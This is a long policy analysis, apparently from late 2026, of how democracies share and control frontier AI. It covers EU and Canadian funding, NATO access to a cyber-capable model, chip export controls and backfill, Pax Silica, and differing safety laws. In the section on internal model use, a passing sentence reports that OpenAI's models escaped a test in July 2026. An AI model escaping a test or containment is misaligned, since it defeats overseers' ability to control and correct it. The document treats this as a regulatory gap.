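An ally may also come under American pressure. In July 2026, Washington was reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. The Little Tech Association, writing for 179 founders and companies, asked officials to distinguish services run from a rival country from published models that American firms host themselves. Woodward and Rogoyski draw the same distinction and warn that if the United States gets used to deciding which foreign open models its own firms and its allies may use, both an ally's main supplier and its fallback could be subject to American decisions.

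Publishing a strong European model would avoid concerns about a model's Chinese origin, but attackers could still use it. If EUROPA did approach the frontier, the model meant to protect Europe if its access is cut off would also help criminals everywhere, including in the United States.

### What Europe and Canada have paid for since June

European and Canadian leaders have made many announcements since the order, but they have committed much less money than they have mentioned.

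Canada acted first, announcing on 29 October that it would invest C$1.6 billion (about US$1.1 billion) in the Canadian developer Cohere, according to The Standard's *From minerals to AI, EU and Canada to forge new alliance* (2026). The investment is roughly a fifth to a third of the cost of one 100,000-chip cluster. The next day, at a summit in Montreal, Canada and the EU launched an "Alliance for the Future". The EU welcomed Canada into EuroHPC, as The Brussels Times' *Canada–EU pact targets resilience in supply chains, digital trade and LNG* reports, which should give Canadian researchers and start-ups access to European supercomputers. The two sides also said they intended to work together on cloud services, computing and AI models, and WAM's *EU, Canada launch strategic alliance covering AI, critical minerals, Ukraine support* (2026) adds that Canada will take part in Galileo.

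EU leaders held their first in-depth discussion of AI in Dublin on 13 November. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said Europe needed at least €500 billion of investment for "tech sovereignty" and was mobilising about €30 billion for seven gigafactories, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning*. The leaders put off further discussion until 5 February 2027. According to InfoCom (2026), António Costa, who chairs their meetings, said much of the extra money would have to come from the next long-term EU budget.

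Twelve days later the Commission announced a Sovereign Tech Equity Fund, which would buy stakes in European technology companies. The Commission hopes to raise €50 billion but has allocated no budget, according to TelecomTV's *EC preps €50bn sovereign tech equity fund*. The fund depends on the same EU budget for 2028 to 2034, which leaders failed to agree on in October. Sweden's prime minister called the budget's proposed total "too big and too expensive", and Germany's chancellor also objected, according to Fakti.bg's *EU ends Brussels summit without budget deal*.

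President Macron and the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, then hosted a meeting in Paris on 2 December. Eight companies, including ASML, Airbus, Siemens and the French AI developer Mistral, promised to cooperate on computing capacity, chip design and industrial AI. The French presidency said their projects could add up to €150 billion a year to Europe's economy by 2030 to 2035. Macron acknowledged that the projects had no timelines or budgets yet, according to UNN's *Europe no longer wants to depend on the US and China* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News (2026) reports that another 80 companies presented about 30 projects worth more than €3 billion.

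The most definite result in Paris was a non-profit research laboratory, the European Future AI Initiative, backed by seven countries. Companies pledged €800 million over five years, but Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* reports that this includes unstated shares of computing time and engineering help. One of the two founding companies it names is AMD, an American chip designer. The governments are still studying whether to provide 100 million hours of chip time a year, which would keep about 11,400 chips running continuously, or a ninth of the chips in one gigafactory.

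| Measure | Amount | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian investment in Cohere | C$1.6 billion | The government has announced it |
| Company support for the European laboratory | €800 million over five years | Companies have pledged it, partly in kind |
| Public computing for the laboratory | 100 million chip hours a year | Seven governments are studying it |
| Projects from 80 companies in Paris | Over €3 billion | Companies have presented them |
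| Seven gigafactories | About €30 billion | The Commission is mobilising the money |
| Sovereign Tech Equity Fund | €50 billion | No budget yet |
| "Tech sovereignty" as a whole | At least €500 billion | An estimate of what Europe needs |

The June order cannot explain all of this. The Commission opened the competition that EUROPA won in February, and the EU and Canada signed a memorandum on AI in December 2025. According to IO+'s *ASML, Airbus and Siemens launch European tech coalition* (2026), ASML put €1.3 billion into Mistral in 2025 and another €400 million in September 2026, but it needed the second sum to keep its stake at about 11 per cent. Tariffs and American territorial threats had already given Canada and the EU reasons to move closer. The order probably made existing plans more urgent. Von der Leyen said in Paris that Europe should invest where dependence was riskiest, because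 the United States and China had both restricted access to technology.

None of these measures obviously takes money away from joint security work with the United States. Blablová and colleagues recommend cooperation with foreign partners alongside European development, and the Commission said in April that it was discussing a new digital dialogue with Washington. But closer ties between other allies can cause friction. President Trump called the idea of a union between Canada and the EU "laughable" and "a hostile act". Prime Minister Mark Carney replied that the United States would also benefit if Canada had more partners.

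### NATO and unequal access

Military allies have a particular reason to worry about access because they plan to fight together and connect their networks. NATO leaders were due to meet in Ankara on 7 and 8 July 2026, a week after the United States lifted its June order. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* that American agencies, including the NSA, were testing Claude Mythos for cyber defence and espionage, while only a few other countries, including Britain, were initially allowed to evaluate it. She expected the official agenda to barely mention the dispute, although European governments were asking for access and developing their own military AI.

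NATO commanders already plan around unequal equipment, since only some members have stealth aircraft or spy satellites. A cyber-capable model creates a more awkward inequality because it can find flaws in systems that the allies share. In one government test, Mythos found vulnerabilities in classified American systems within hours. If an American team found a flaw in software that Polish and Canadian forces also use, those forces would depend on Washington to tell them. Washington might delay so that it could exploit the flaw against an enemy first. But keeping the flaw secret would be risky for the United States too, because an intruder could enter through a Polish network and reach American data on a connected one.

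Joint planning could also suffer. If American officers used a model to turn sensor reports into a list of targets in ten minutes, and an allied staff without one took three hours, the commander would have to wait for the allies, leave them out, or act on an American assessment they had no time to check. If the allies had access only through an American API, the plan would depend on that access lasting throughout the operation, so a sensible planner would keep a slower method ready and rehearse it.

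Each ally could build its own military model, but their forces might then struggle to exchange data, or their models might give conflicting answers from the same reports. NATO has long handled similar problems with ammunition and radio links by agreeing on common standards. Standards for military AI's input and output data would let an ally switch from an American model to another without rebuilding the systems around it. They would also make it easier to give different allies different models, which would be useful if Washington is unwilling to share its best one.

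These predictions are based on how alliances work, not on an exercise in which some forces had a frontier model and others didn't. Such an exercise would be fairly easy to run. Commanders could repeat one scenario with full access, partial access and access cut off halfway through, then compare how long decisions took and how many mistakes the staffs made.

### The value of a second supplier

A second supplier of models or data centres protects allies against accidents, attacks and bankruptcies as well as export controls, so the duplication is not wasted even though allies could in theory share the best ones. In July 2026 Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta, Mistral and other companies argued in a statement that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure that outsiders cannot inspect. Several signatories sell chips or publish open models, so they had a commercial interest in making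 this argument, and the leading closed-model developers did not sign. The argument is still sound, and the US government also follows it. In a June 2026 memorandum, it told its national-security agencies to use models from diverse suppliers.

The United States could benefit from its allies' duplicate models. If an attack or a safety problem forced the main American developers offline, a working Canadian or French model could keep defences running at some American hospitals. Different models also often find different flaws in the same code, so a somewhat weaker model can still add to the common defence.

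A second supplier helps less the more weaknesses it shares with the first. Suppose each of two suppliers has a 10 per cent chance of being unavailable when a hospital needs it. If their failures are unrelated, both are down only 1 per cent of the time. If half of each supplier's risk comes from a cloud company they both use, both are down at least 5 per cent of the time. Europe's new models could easily share such a weakness with American ones, because they will mostly run on the same chips.

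A few European companies are trying to develop their own AI hardware. The French firm SiPearl and the Dutch firm Axelera AI are preparing a server that combines a French processor with a Dutch AI chip, according to IO+'s *France and the Netherlands want EU to build its own AI hardware* (2026). The companies in Paris also want a European chip design centre. Someone would still have to manufacture the chips, and Libnanews' *IA industrielle : huit groupes européens veulent concevoir leurs propres puces* reports that the plan names no site for a new factory.

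## Do controls on chips work if other democracies do not match them?

An export control keeps a product from a buyer only if nobody else will sell it. When one country's controls block a sale, suppliers in another country may sell the product instead, which is called backfill. Preventing backfill is the main reason the United States asks its allies to match its controls on chips and the machines that make them.

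### How backfill works

Suppose a buyer gets 70 per cent of its supply of a product from country A and 30 per cent from country B. If A stops its sales and B's firms expand enough to replace half of A's share, the buyer loses 35 per cent of its supply. A's firms lose all their sales to the buyer, which is twice the amount the buyer loses, and B's firms more than double their sales.

The table shows how the result changes if B behaves differently or the buyer starts making the product itself. Figures are out of the 100 units the buyer used to receive.

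| What happens | Buyer's loss | Change in A's sales | Change in B's sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stops, B replaces half of A's share | 35 | -70 | +35 |
| The same, and the buyer makes 15 itself | 20 | -70 | +35 |
| A stops, B sells only what it sold before | 70 | -70 | 0 |
| Both stop | 100 | -70 | -30 |
| Both stop, and the buyer makes 40 itself | 60 | -70 | -30 |

B can double the effect of A's control without giving up any existing sales, by not taking A's customers. An ally that refuses to match a control might agree to that, though its firms would notice the 35 units of new business it was turning down.

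The effect of a control also depends on how quickly B can increase production. If B's factories need a year to expand, the buyer loses 70 units in the first year and 35 in each later year. In an industry where products are out of date after two or three years, a one-year shortage of the newest version may be most of what a control can achieve.

The example treats A's and B's products as interchangeable, but a chip factory needs many kinds of machine. Lithography machines print the circuit patterns, others etch them into the silicon or deposit new layers, and inspection machines look for faults. A factory that lacks any one of these can't make good chips, so a country that is the only source of one kind can block advanced production on its own. The Netherlands can do this because ASML is the only maker of EUV lithography machines. In etching, Tokyo Electron of Japan competes with Lam Research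 and Applied Materials of the United States, so an American control needs a Japanese one to match. Dutch controls on the generation of lithography machines before EUV also need Japan to match them, because Nikon makes a rival machine.

### American, Japanese and Dutch controls on machines

The United States restricted sales of advanced chip-making machines to China on 7 October 2022, along with its first broad controls on AI chips. The Dutch government had kept extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines out of China since 2019, but the Dutch company ASML could still sell older deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion machines there. Japan's controls on 23 kinds of equipment took effect on 23 July 2023, nine and a half months after the American ones. The Netherlands began to require licences for the more advanced DUV immersion machines on 1 September 2023, but ASML could deliver some of them until the end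 of that year under licences already granted.

Chinese chip makers used the time to buy equipment. ASML's revenue from China rose from about €2.9 billion in 2022 to €7.3 billion in 2023 and €10.2 billion in 2024. China's share of the company's total revenue rose from 14 per cent in 2022 to 36 per cent in 2024. A select committee of the US House of Representatives reported in October 2025 that Chinese firms had bought $38 billion of equipment from the world's five largest suppliers in 2024, 66 per cent more than in 2022. It also found that Japanese and Dutch companies had sold to some Chinese firms that American companies were not allowed to supply.

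Unlike that finding, the totals are not direct evidence of backfill. American suppliers' sales to China also rose over these years, mostly in older kinds of machine that no government controlled. ASML was also working through a backlog of Chinese orders, and Chinese firms were stockpiling because they expected tighter rules. The totals are clearer evidence that the three governments left a large trade uncontrolled, and that announcing a control months in advance gives buyers time to stockpile.

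The gaps between the countries' rules have since narrowed, partly because the United States applied its own law to foreign-made machines. In October 2023 it began requiring licences to ship two older ASML models to advanced Chinese factories, and the Dutch government took over that licensing in September 2024. In December 2024 the United States extended its controls to more foreign-made equipment but exempted countries with comparable rules, including Japan and the Netherlands, so an ally that matched the controls could keep its firms under its own law.

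The United States has also pressed European governments to control components for lithography machines, according to *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security* (Calcara and Meyers, 2026). The aim was to keep China from building a rival to ASML, and the controls would affect the German firms Zeiss, Trumpf and BASF.

In December 2026 Congress was adding the MATCH Act to its annual defence bill. According to IO+, the act would further restrict selling ASML's DUV immersion machines to Chinese customers and servicing them. The machines need spare parts and regular maintenance, so a ban on servicing could reduce the output of those China already has. The Dutch and French governments strongly oppose the act.

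### COCOM, Wassenaar and encryption

Democracies have matched their controls more closely in the past. In 1949 the United States and its allies founded the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM) to keep military technology from the Soviet bloc. It grew to 17 members, who agreed on lists of controlled goods. A member needed the consent of all the others to sell a listed item as an exception, which made it difficult for one member to openly sell what another withheld.

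The members did not always agree on how much a control was worth. In the 1950s they restricted trade with China more tightly than trade with the Soviet Union. Britain abandoned the extra restrictions in 1957 and other members followed, but the United States kept a near-total embargo on China until 1971. For those 14 years, American firms stayed out of a market that firms in allied countries could supply.

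Matching rules also depend on enforcement, because companies can evade them. In the early 1980s, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway sold the Soviet Union equipment for milling quieter submarine propellers and misdescribed the equipment to their governments.

COCOM closed in 1994, and the Wassenaar Arrangement replaced it in 1996. Its 42 members, which include Russia but not China, agree by consensus on lists of controlled items, but each decides for itself which sales to license. A member may approve a sale that another has refused, and is expected only to report it to the others. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) names Wassenaar among the models for controlling the computing power used to train AI. Wassenaar is a poor model for controls on AI chips in one respect, because Russia can block any addition to the lists.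 Since the invasion of Ukraine, like-minded members have increasingly adopted new controls nationally, outside the arrangement.

COCOM also had an easier task because the Soviet Union was a minor customer for most Western firms. China is the largest market for chip-making machines, so matching the controls now costs an ally much more.

The encryption controls of the 1990s show how export controls can fail when products are easy to copy. The United States generally limited exported software to 40-bit keys, which have about a trillion possible values. In 1995 a French student broke one in eight days with spare computers. Meanwhile, foreign developers sold stronger products, and by 1999 researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries. The United States relaxed most of the controls in 2000. Some websites still supported the weak export versions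 years later, and in 2015 researchers showed that attackers could use this to attack ordinary users.

Foreign suppliers could replace encryption software almost at once because writing it took only a programmer and a published method, which are not enough to replace an EUV machine. Open-weight models are much more like encryption software than like chips.

### Smuggled and rented chips

AI chips are easier to smuggle than lithography machines. A smuggler can carry chips in a suitcase, while a lithography machine weighs many tonnes and needs its maker's engineers. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Smuggling works like backfill, except that the replacements come from A's own factories.

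Chinese companies could also rent access to advanced AI chips they were not allowed to buy. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of these chips as American controls tightened. Data centres there sold computing time to customers in China. A US rule of October 2023 banned exports to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but did not expressly mention renting.

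The Biden administration tried to deal with third countries through the AI diffusion rule, which it published on 15 January 2025. The rule divided the world into three tiers:

- The United States and 18 close allies would have had few restrictions: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan.
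- Most other countries would have faced licensing and limits on how many advanced chips they could import.
- China, Russia and other countries under arms embargoes would have remained almost entirely cut off.

The rule also controlled the weights of models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, but exempted open-weight models. Ten thousand H100 chips running at full speed would take about four months to perform that many operations.

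Only ten of the EU's 27 members were among the 18 allies. Calcara and Meyers point out that Greece, Portugal, Poland and the three Baltic states were in the middle tier despite strongly supporting American security policy. The tiers were supposed to reflect how well a country could prevent smuggling, but goods move freely within the EU. EU leaders feared the rule would undermine the single market. A German cloud company, for example, could have bought chips for Frankfurt more easily than for Warsaw.

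Calcara and Meyers call this probably the lowest point in transatlantic relations on AI. In May 2025, before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule. It promised a replacement, but according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), companies were then unsure for 18 months which parts of the old guidance still applied.

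### The H200 and three barriers to agreement

Controls can also fail because the country leading them changes its policy. In April 2025 the United States blocked sales to China of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier controls. It reversed that decision in July, reportedly in return for 15 per cent of the revenue from those sales. In December President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China the H200, which has about six times the H20's processing performance, for a 25 per cent fee. According to Reiners, the administration reasoned that restricting China's access would only give the market to Huawei.

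Whether or not that argument is right, selling advanced AI chips to China gives allies less reason to match American controls. The Netherlands withholds chipmaking machines so that China can't make these chips. If China can buy them from Nvidia, the Dutch controls cost ASML sales and provide less security than the Dutch government expected, while an American company gains.

In a paper published by both the Brussels think tank CERRE and the Atlantic Council, Calcara and Meyers identify three barriers to agreement between the EU and the United States.

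American policy on chip controls is unpredictable. European leaders see three aims competing within it: denying technology to rivals, preserving an industrial lead, and gaining leverage in trade deals. They worry that any control could change in the next deal with China. European countries can also be hurt by disputes they have no part in. When Washington extended its controls to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies in September 2025, China restricted rare earth exports in response, which affected European manufacturers too.

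Another barrier is that the EU has no single position on China, because its member states disagree about the threat. This barrier may be shrinking. Reiners writes that the EU now treats China as a "systemic rival", and that France and Germany want a tool that could close whole European markets to Chinese goods.

Finally, Washington gives too little weight to its allies' interests. Calcara and Meyers say this was somewhat true under Biden, and that the second Trump administration sees allies mainly as export destinations.

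Disagreement about China would prevent a deal even between governments that trusted each other, but Washington could do much to lower the other two barriers. The EU and the United States cooperated closely on export controls against Russia after 2022, when they agreed about the danger. Calcara and Meyers suggest starting with older kinds of chip, where both sides fear that subsidised Chinese producers will drive their own out of the market.

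### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is the Trump administration's attempt to organise allies around the AI supply chain. The United States launched it as a non-binding declaration in December 2025 with Britain, Japan, South Korea, Israel, Singapore and Australia, according to infoLibre's *La Unión Europea se une a la Pax Silica*. Its architect, Under Secretary of State for Economic Affairs Jacob Helberg, argues that the G7 and G20 are badly suited to the task.

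The EU at first stayed out of Pax Silica. France was among the most vocal sceptics and called it an attempt to "colonize Europe", according to a Euronews report cited by Tao (2026) in *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Reiners reports that France dropped its objections after informal assurances that members would not have to copy American chip controls, such as those on ASML's machines.

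Roberto Viola, a senior Commission official, signed the EU's declaration joining the American Pax Silica initiative in Washington on 23 June 2026 (date from ABC Color, *La alianza de EE.UU. para suministros de IA frente a China crece*, 2026). Germany, Greece and the Netherlands also signed, according to XYZ.pl's *UE podpisała deklarację w sprawie przystąpienia do amerykańskiej inicjatywy Pax Silica*. Viola mainly asked for guaranteed access to American chips and models, but the United States did not promise this, even informally. The EU made no promise to prevent backfill when it joined.

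On 15 November ten countries signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. Qatar and the Emirates are not democracies. The signatories want to protect "sensitive technologies", which the State Department's text, reprinted by Tulsa Today, defines as goods, software, materials and knowledge that would give hostile actors a military or intelligence advantage or undue economic leverage. They also want to protect "critical infrastructure", which includes the ports, energy systems and digital platforms on which AI supply chains depend.

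The signatories also resolved to set up working groups. The State Department proposed five:

- pro-innovation policy
- adoption of AI in key sectors
- supply chain cooperation
- safe harbours and supply chain security hubs
- AI security and resilience

Officials at the meeting discussed what the groups could deliver within six months, according to WAM's *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026).

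The San Francisco declaration stresses cooperation in enforcing "our respective policies" on export controls. Each government keeps its own rules, and the declaration does not oblige it to match another's or to stop its companies from making sales that another country has blocked. Key4biz's *Prende vita la “dichiarazione di San Francisco” sulla corsa all’AI* adds that the declaration is not binding and provides no money. It could still help if customs officers in ten countries exchange the names of suspected smugglers. But the Netherlands and Taiwan have not signed it, and their companies ASML and TSMC are the two most important chokepoints in chip production.

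European governments had objected before the signing. Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) lists their concerns as vague definitions, the term "superintelligence" and risks to the EU's freedom to regulate. A footnote in the final text partly addresses the concern about terminology by letting participants read "super intelligence" as "artificial intelligence". The definitions are still broad. For example, "undue economic leverage" could describe almost any product with few suppliers, including many American ones.

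Helberg expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the Commission to sign the following week, according to UA.News' *US and nine countries sign AI supply chain security declaration*. Searches up to early December found no report that any of them had signed.

China's foreign ministry criticised "exclusive groupings" (Tseng, 2026, *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact*). In August, Washington drafted a letter telling partners that they could not also join China's AI framework (Stanciuc, 2026, *Pax Silica*).

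### The rule on remote access

On the day of the signing, the Commerce Department's export control bureau, BIS, released its rule on remote access to computing power. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to keep companies from getting around existing restrictions by using data centres in third countries.

Under a US rule, an exporter needs a licence to send chips to a data centre if it knows the centre will give companies from China or certain other countries more computing power than about 750 H100s provide, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At full speed, 750 H100s would need more than four years to perform 10^26 operations, so the limit is far below what a frontier developer needs for training. Data centres that share work count as one. The rule also applies to chips already abroad if their owner starts renting them to such customers.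 Data centres already doing so have 90 days to obtain a licence, according to National Law Review.

BIS separately requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because it sees a higher risk of diversion there. Singapore had signed the San Francisco Declaration that same day. Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports, so a French cloud company building a data centre in Singapore needs a licence that its American competitor can avoid. This gives allies some reason to suspect that the rule is meant to help American companies as well as protect security.

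A legal challenge could overturn some or all of the rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity was not an export, and that the agency had supported the Remote Access Security Act, which has not become law.

Enforcement depends heavily on other governments, since American officials can't freely inspect a data centre in Johor or Jakarta. The US government is also divided. According to Business Today, Trump ordered a crackdown in November on companies suspected of smuggling Nvidia chips, reportedly over the opposition of his Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* reports that Nvidia's advanced B300 chips turned up around the same time in a data centre used by China Telecom.

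### Would matched controls speed up Chinese substitution?

Even a control that every democracy matches may have a drawback, because it gives the buyer a stronger reason to make the product itself. Calcara and Meyers argue that export controls have accelerated China's efforts to make advanced chips. In 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre chip that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC had made without EUV machines. Something similar can happen between democracies. After Japan tightened controls on chip-making materials for South Korea in 2019, Japanese suppliers faced lower demand as production shifted and customers diversified their suppliers.

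In the earlier example, A's unmatched control leaves the buyer short of 35 units. If the buyer adds 5 units of its own production each year, it closes the gap after seven years, having gone without 140 units in total. A matched control leaves it short of 100 units. If it then works much harder and adds 20 units a year, it closes the gap after five years, having gone without 300 units. The matched control denies the buyer more than twice as much, but the buyer ends up able to supply itself completely and perhaps to export.

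The better outcome for A and B depends on when the product matters most. They should prefer the matched control if the next few years of AI development are decisive, but they may prefer to keep the buyer dependent if they expect a rivalry lasting decades.

It is hard to tell how much of China's effort to make its own chips is a response to controls, because its government was already spending heavily on a domestic chip industry in 2014, before the restrictions of 2022. Selling chips to China also does not reliably keep it dependent on foreign suppliers. When the United States allowed Nvidia to sell the H20 there in 2025, Beijing told large technology companies to stop buying it.

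Chinese production was still limited in June 2025, when Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Yet Chinese models have stayed close to American ones despite using far less computing power, so a shortage of chips does not lead to an equally large gap between models. The shortage may have more effect on how many customers Chinese companies can serve and how many experiments they can run.

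The risk of substitution also differs between products. Chinese firms already make competitive etching machines, so a control on those mostly shifts customers to them, even when allies match it. They are much further from a working replacement for EUV machines, so a control on those can last long enough to justify the losses to allies who join it.

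## What happens when democracies set different safety rules for the same models?

Safety rules can differ between democracies more than chip controls can. A test that California requires is just as useful if Japan doesn't require it. A developer usually trains a frontier model once and sells it in many countries, so one strict government may protect users in all of them. But developers may find ways around the strict rules, and governments may relax them to compete.

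### The rules in December 2026

The EU has the widest powers. Its AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Every provider must document its models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains. Providers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California and New York set their thresholds at 10^26, so the EU's strictest duties can apply to a model that is exempt from both state laws.

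The Commission's AI Office enforces the rules for general-purpose models. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the office can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order the provider to correct problems and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU. It sent its first requests for information in late August. In some, it asked developers about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor models after release. It sent others to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

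The office still relies heavily on what developers choose to declare. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter from researchers and campaigners who want the EU to be able to check for itself what companies claim about computing power and test results.

The United States has no comparable federal statute. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is voluntary. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of its terms as "police yourselves". Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers: technical controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives the findings. The accord does not provide for a government-appointed auditor or a common test method.

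American states have gone further. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act has similar requirements and takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, Illinois's SB 315 will also take effect at the start of 2027 and require independent audits.

Britain has no law specifically on frontier models, and AISI tests them by agreement with their developers. Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 lets the government investigate problems and issue guidance. It asks companies to cooperate but sets no fines. Canada's proposed AI law lapsed in January 2025, when the prime minister suspended Parliament.

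| Rules | Legal force | What a large developer must do | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding | Document models; assess and reduce large-scale risks | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | Binding | Publish a safety framework and model reports; send the state summaries of internal risks | $1 million |
| New York RAISE Act | Binding from January 2027 | Much the same, and register with the state | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
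| White House accord | Voluntary | Maintain controls, use an outside auditor, report to the board | None |
| Japan's AI Promotion Act | Mostly guidance | Cooperate with the government | None |
| Britain | No specific law | Nothing specific to frontier models | None |

### One model, from laboratory to European market

Suppose a developer in San Francisco with $40 billion in annual revenue trains a model using 3 × 10^26 operations. Its engineers use the model for two months to write code and run experiments. The developer then offers the model to 20 American companies and later to the public in the United States and Europe.

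During those two months, California has the clearest right to information. According to Mayer Brown (2025), every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it specifies, a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The two months could therefore end before the first summary is due. The summaries are confidential, according to a California State Assembly bill analysis. New York will require similar summaries each quarter.

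Other governments know less. US federal agencies can test the model if the developer offers it under the June 2026 executive order, and Britain's AISI also needs an invitation. The EU's AI Act largely exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. But a developer that plans to sell in Europe must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will pass the 10^25 threshold, so European officials may at least know that it exists.

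None of these authorities can use its AI safety rules to stop the developer from using the model internally. The Commerce Department could send another is-informed letter like the one Anthropic received in June, but it would exclude only foreigners, and its legal basis is doubtful. This gap is serious because models can do harm before anyone sells them, as OpenAI's did when they escaped a test in July 2026.

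The developer has to disclose more when it gives the model to the 20 companies, because California then requires a public report on the model's intended uses, any restrictions on them, the results of risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators. Officials in Tokyo and London can read the report too, though the developer may leave out details to protect security or trade secrets. California can seek a penalty if the developer breaks its own published framework, but its law does not let the state halt the release. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that a group of American business leaders wants government to have the authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models.

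At this stage the EU's powers depend on who gets early access. If all 20 partners are American, the model is not on the European market and the AI Office has little basis for demanding an inspection, but the Act would probably apply if the developer added a single German bank. A developer could therefore postpone its European duties by leaving European organisations off the list, including those that would use the model to find flaws in their own software.

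Once the developer sells the model in Europe, the AI Office can use all its powers. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release, but that developers do not need its approval to launch. Companies that build products on the model can complain to the office, and The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reports that the Commission has also opened a whistleblower channel. This developer could be fined up to $1.2 billion in the EU, or about 11 days' revenue, compared with a maximum of $1 million in California, or about 13 minutes' revenue.

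If the AI Office restricted the model, it would still be on sale in Britain, Canada and Japan. Their governments would have to decide for themselves what to do, perhaps without seeing the office's evidence. A restriction would be much less effective for an open-weight model. The Commission can take a model off the European market, but it can't ensure that one stays available there, as the June order showed.

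### Regulatory arbitrage

Regulatory arbitrage means moving an activity to the jurisdiction with the weakest rules. Shipping companies do this by registering vessels in countries with lax safety or labour law. An AI developer would find it harder, because the main laws depend at least partly on where people use the model. New York's law covers models developed, deployed or operated wholly or partly in the state, and The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* notes that the location of a company's headquarters does not determine whether the law applies. The EU's AI Act applies to models sold in Europe, wherever they were trained. To escape it, a company would have to give up a market of 450 million consumers.

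In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might leave the EU if it couldn't comply with the coming rules. It stayed, and later signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral also signed, according to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Meta did not sign, and X signed only the chapter on safety and security. The EU's AI Act still applies to both companies, so this is not regulatory arbitrage.

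A developer has a better chance of avoiding European rules if it doesn't sell its strongest model in Europe. It could use that model internally, give it to a few American partners and sell Europeans a weaker one. Anthropic and OpenAI have both limited their most capable models to small groups, but they cited security, and nothing suggests they were trying to avoid the EU's AI Act. Exploiting differences between countries' rules is much better documented for chips, which Chinese companies rented in South-East Asia.

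### A race to weaker rules

Governments may weaken their rules even if no developer moves, because they fear falling behind. Suppose a safety rule lowers the chance of a disaster by 5 percentage points. The disaster would do 100 units of damage, 40 of them in the country that sets the rule. The rule therefore prevents an expected 5 units of damage across all countries, but only 2 in the country that sets it. If that country loses 3 units because the rule slows development, its government will drop the rule, although all countries together would be better off if it kept it. Other governments face the same choice, so all of them may end up with weaker rules than they would have agreed on.

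In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) thinks governments already believe that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. He calls this belief the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that it depends on three false premises.

Abiri disputes three premises of the case for deregulation. The first is that deregulation gives a country a lasting lead. He replies that AI capabilities spread too quickly, citing a performance gap between American and Chinese systems that shrank from nine to two per cent in 13 months. The second is that regulation greatly slows innovation. He argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty for investors, and that environmental standards helped to create Tesla and the Chinese carmaker BYD without destroying the car industry. The third is that faster development makes a country safer. He argues that deregulation leaves cyberattacks and misinformation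 unchecked in the near term, and later makes biological weapons easier to build and advanced systems harder to control.

Abiri's evidence on how quickly AI capabilities spread is persuasive, but it also weakens the case for strict rules in a single country. If a Chinese or open-weight model will soon match the best American one, an American safeguard against misuse delays attackers by only a few months, until they can use the other model. That delay still matters because it gives defenders time to fix software. But a short lead is then also valuable, because a government whose defenders get a strong model four months early can find flaws before its rivals do.

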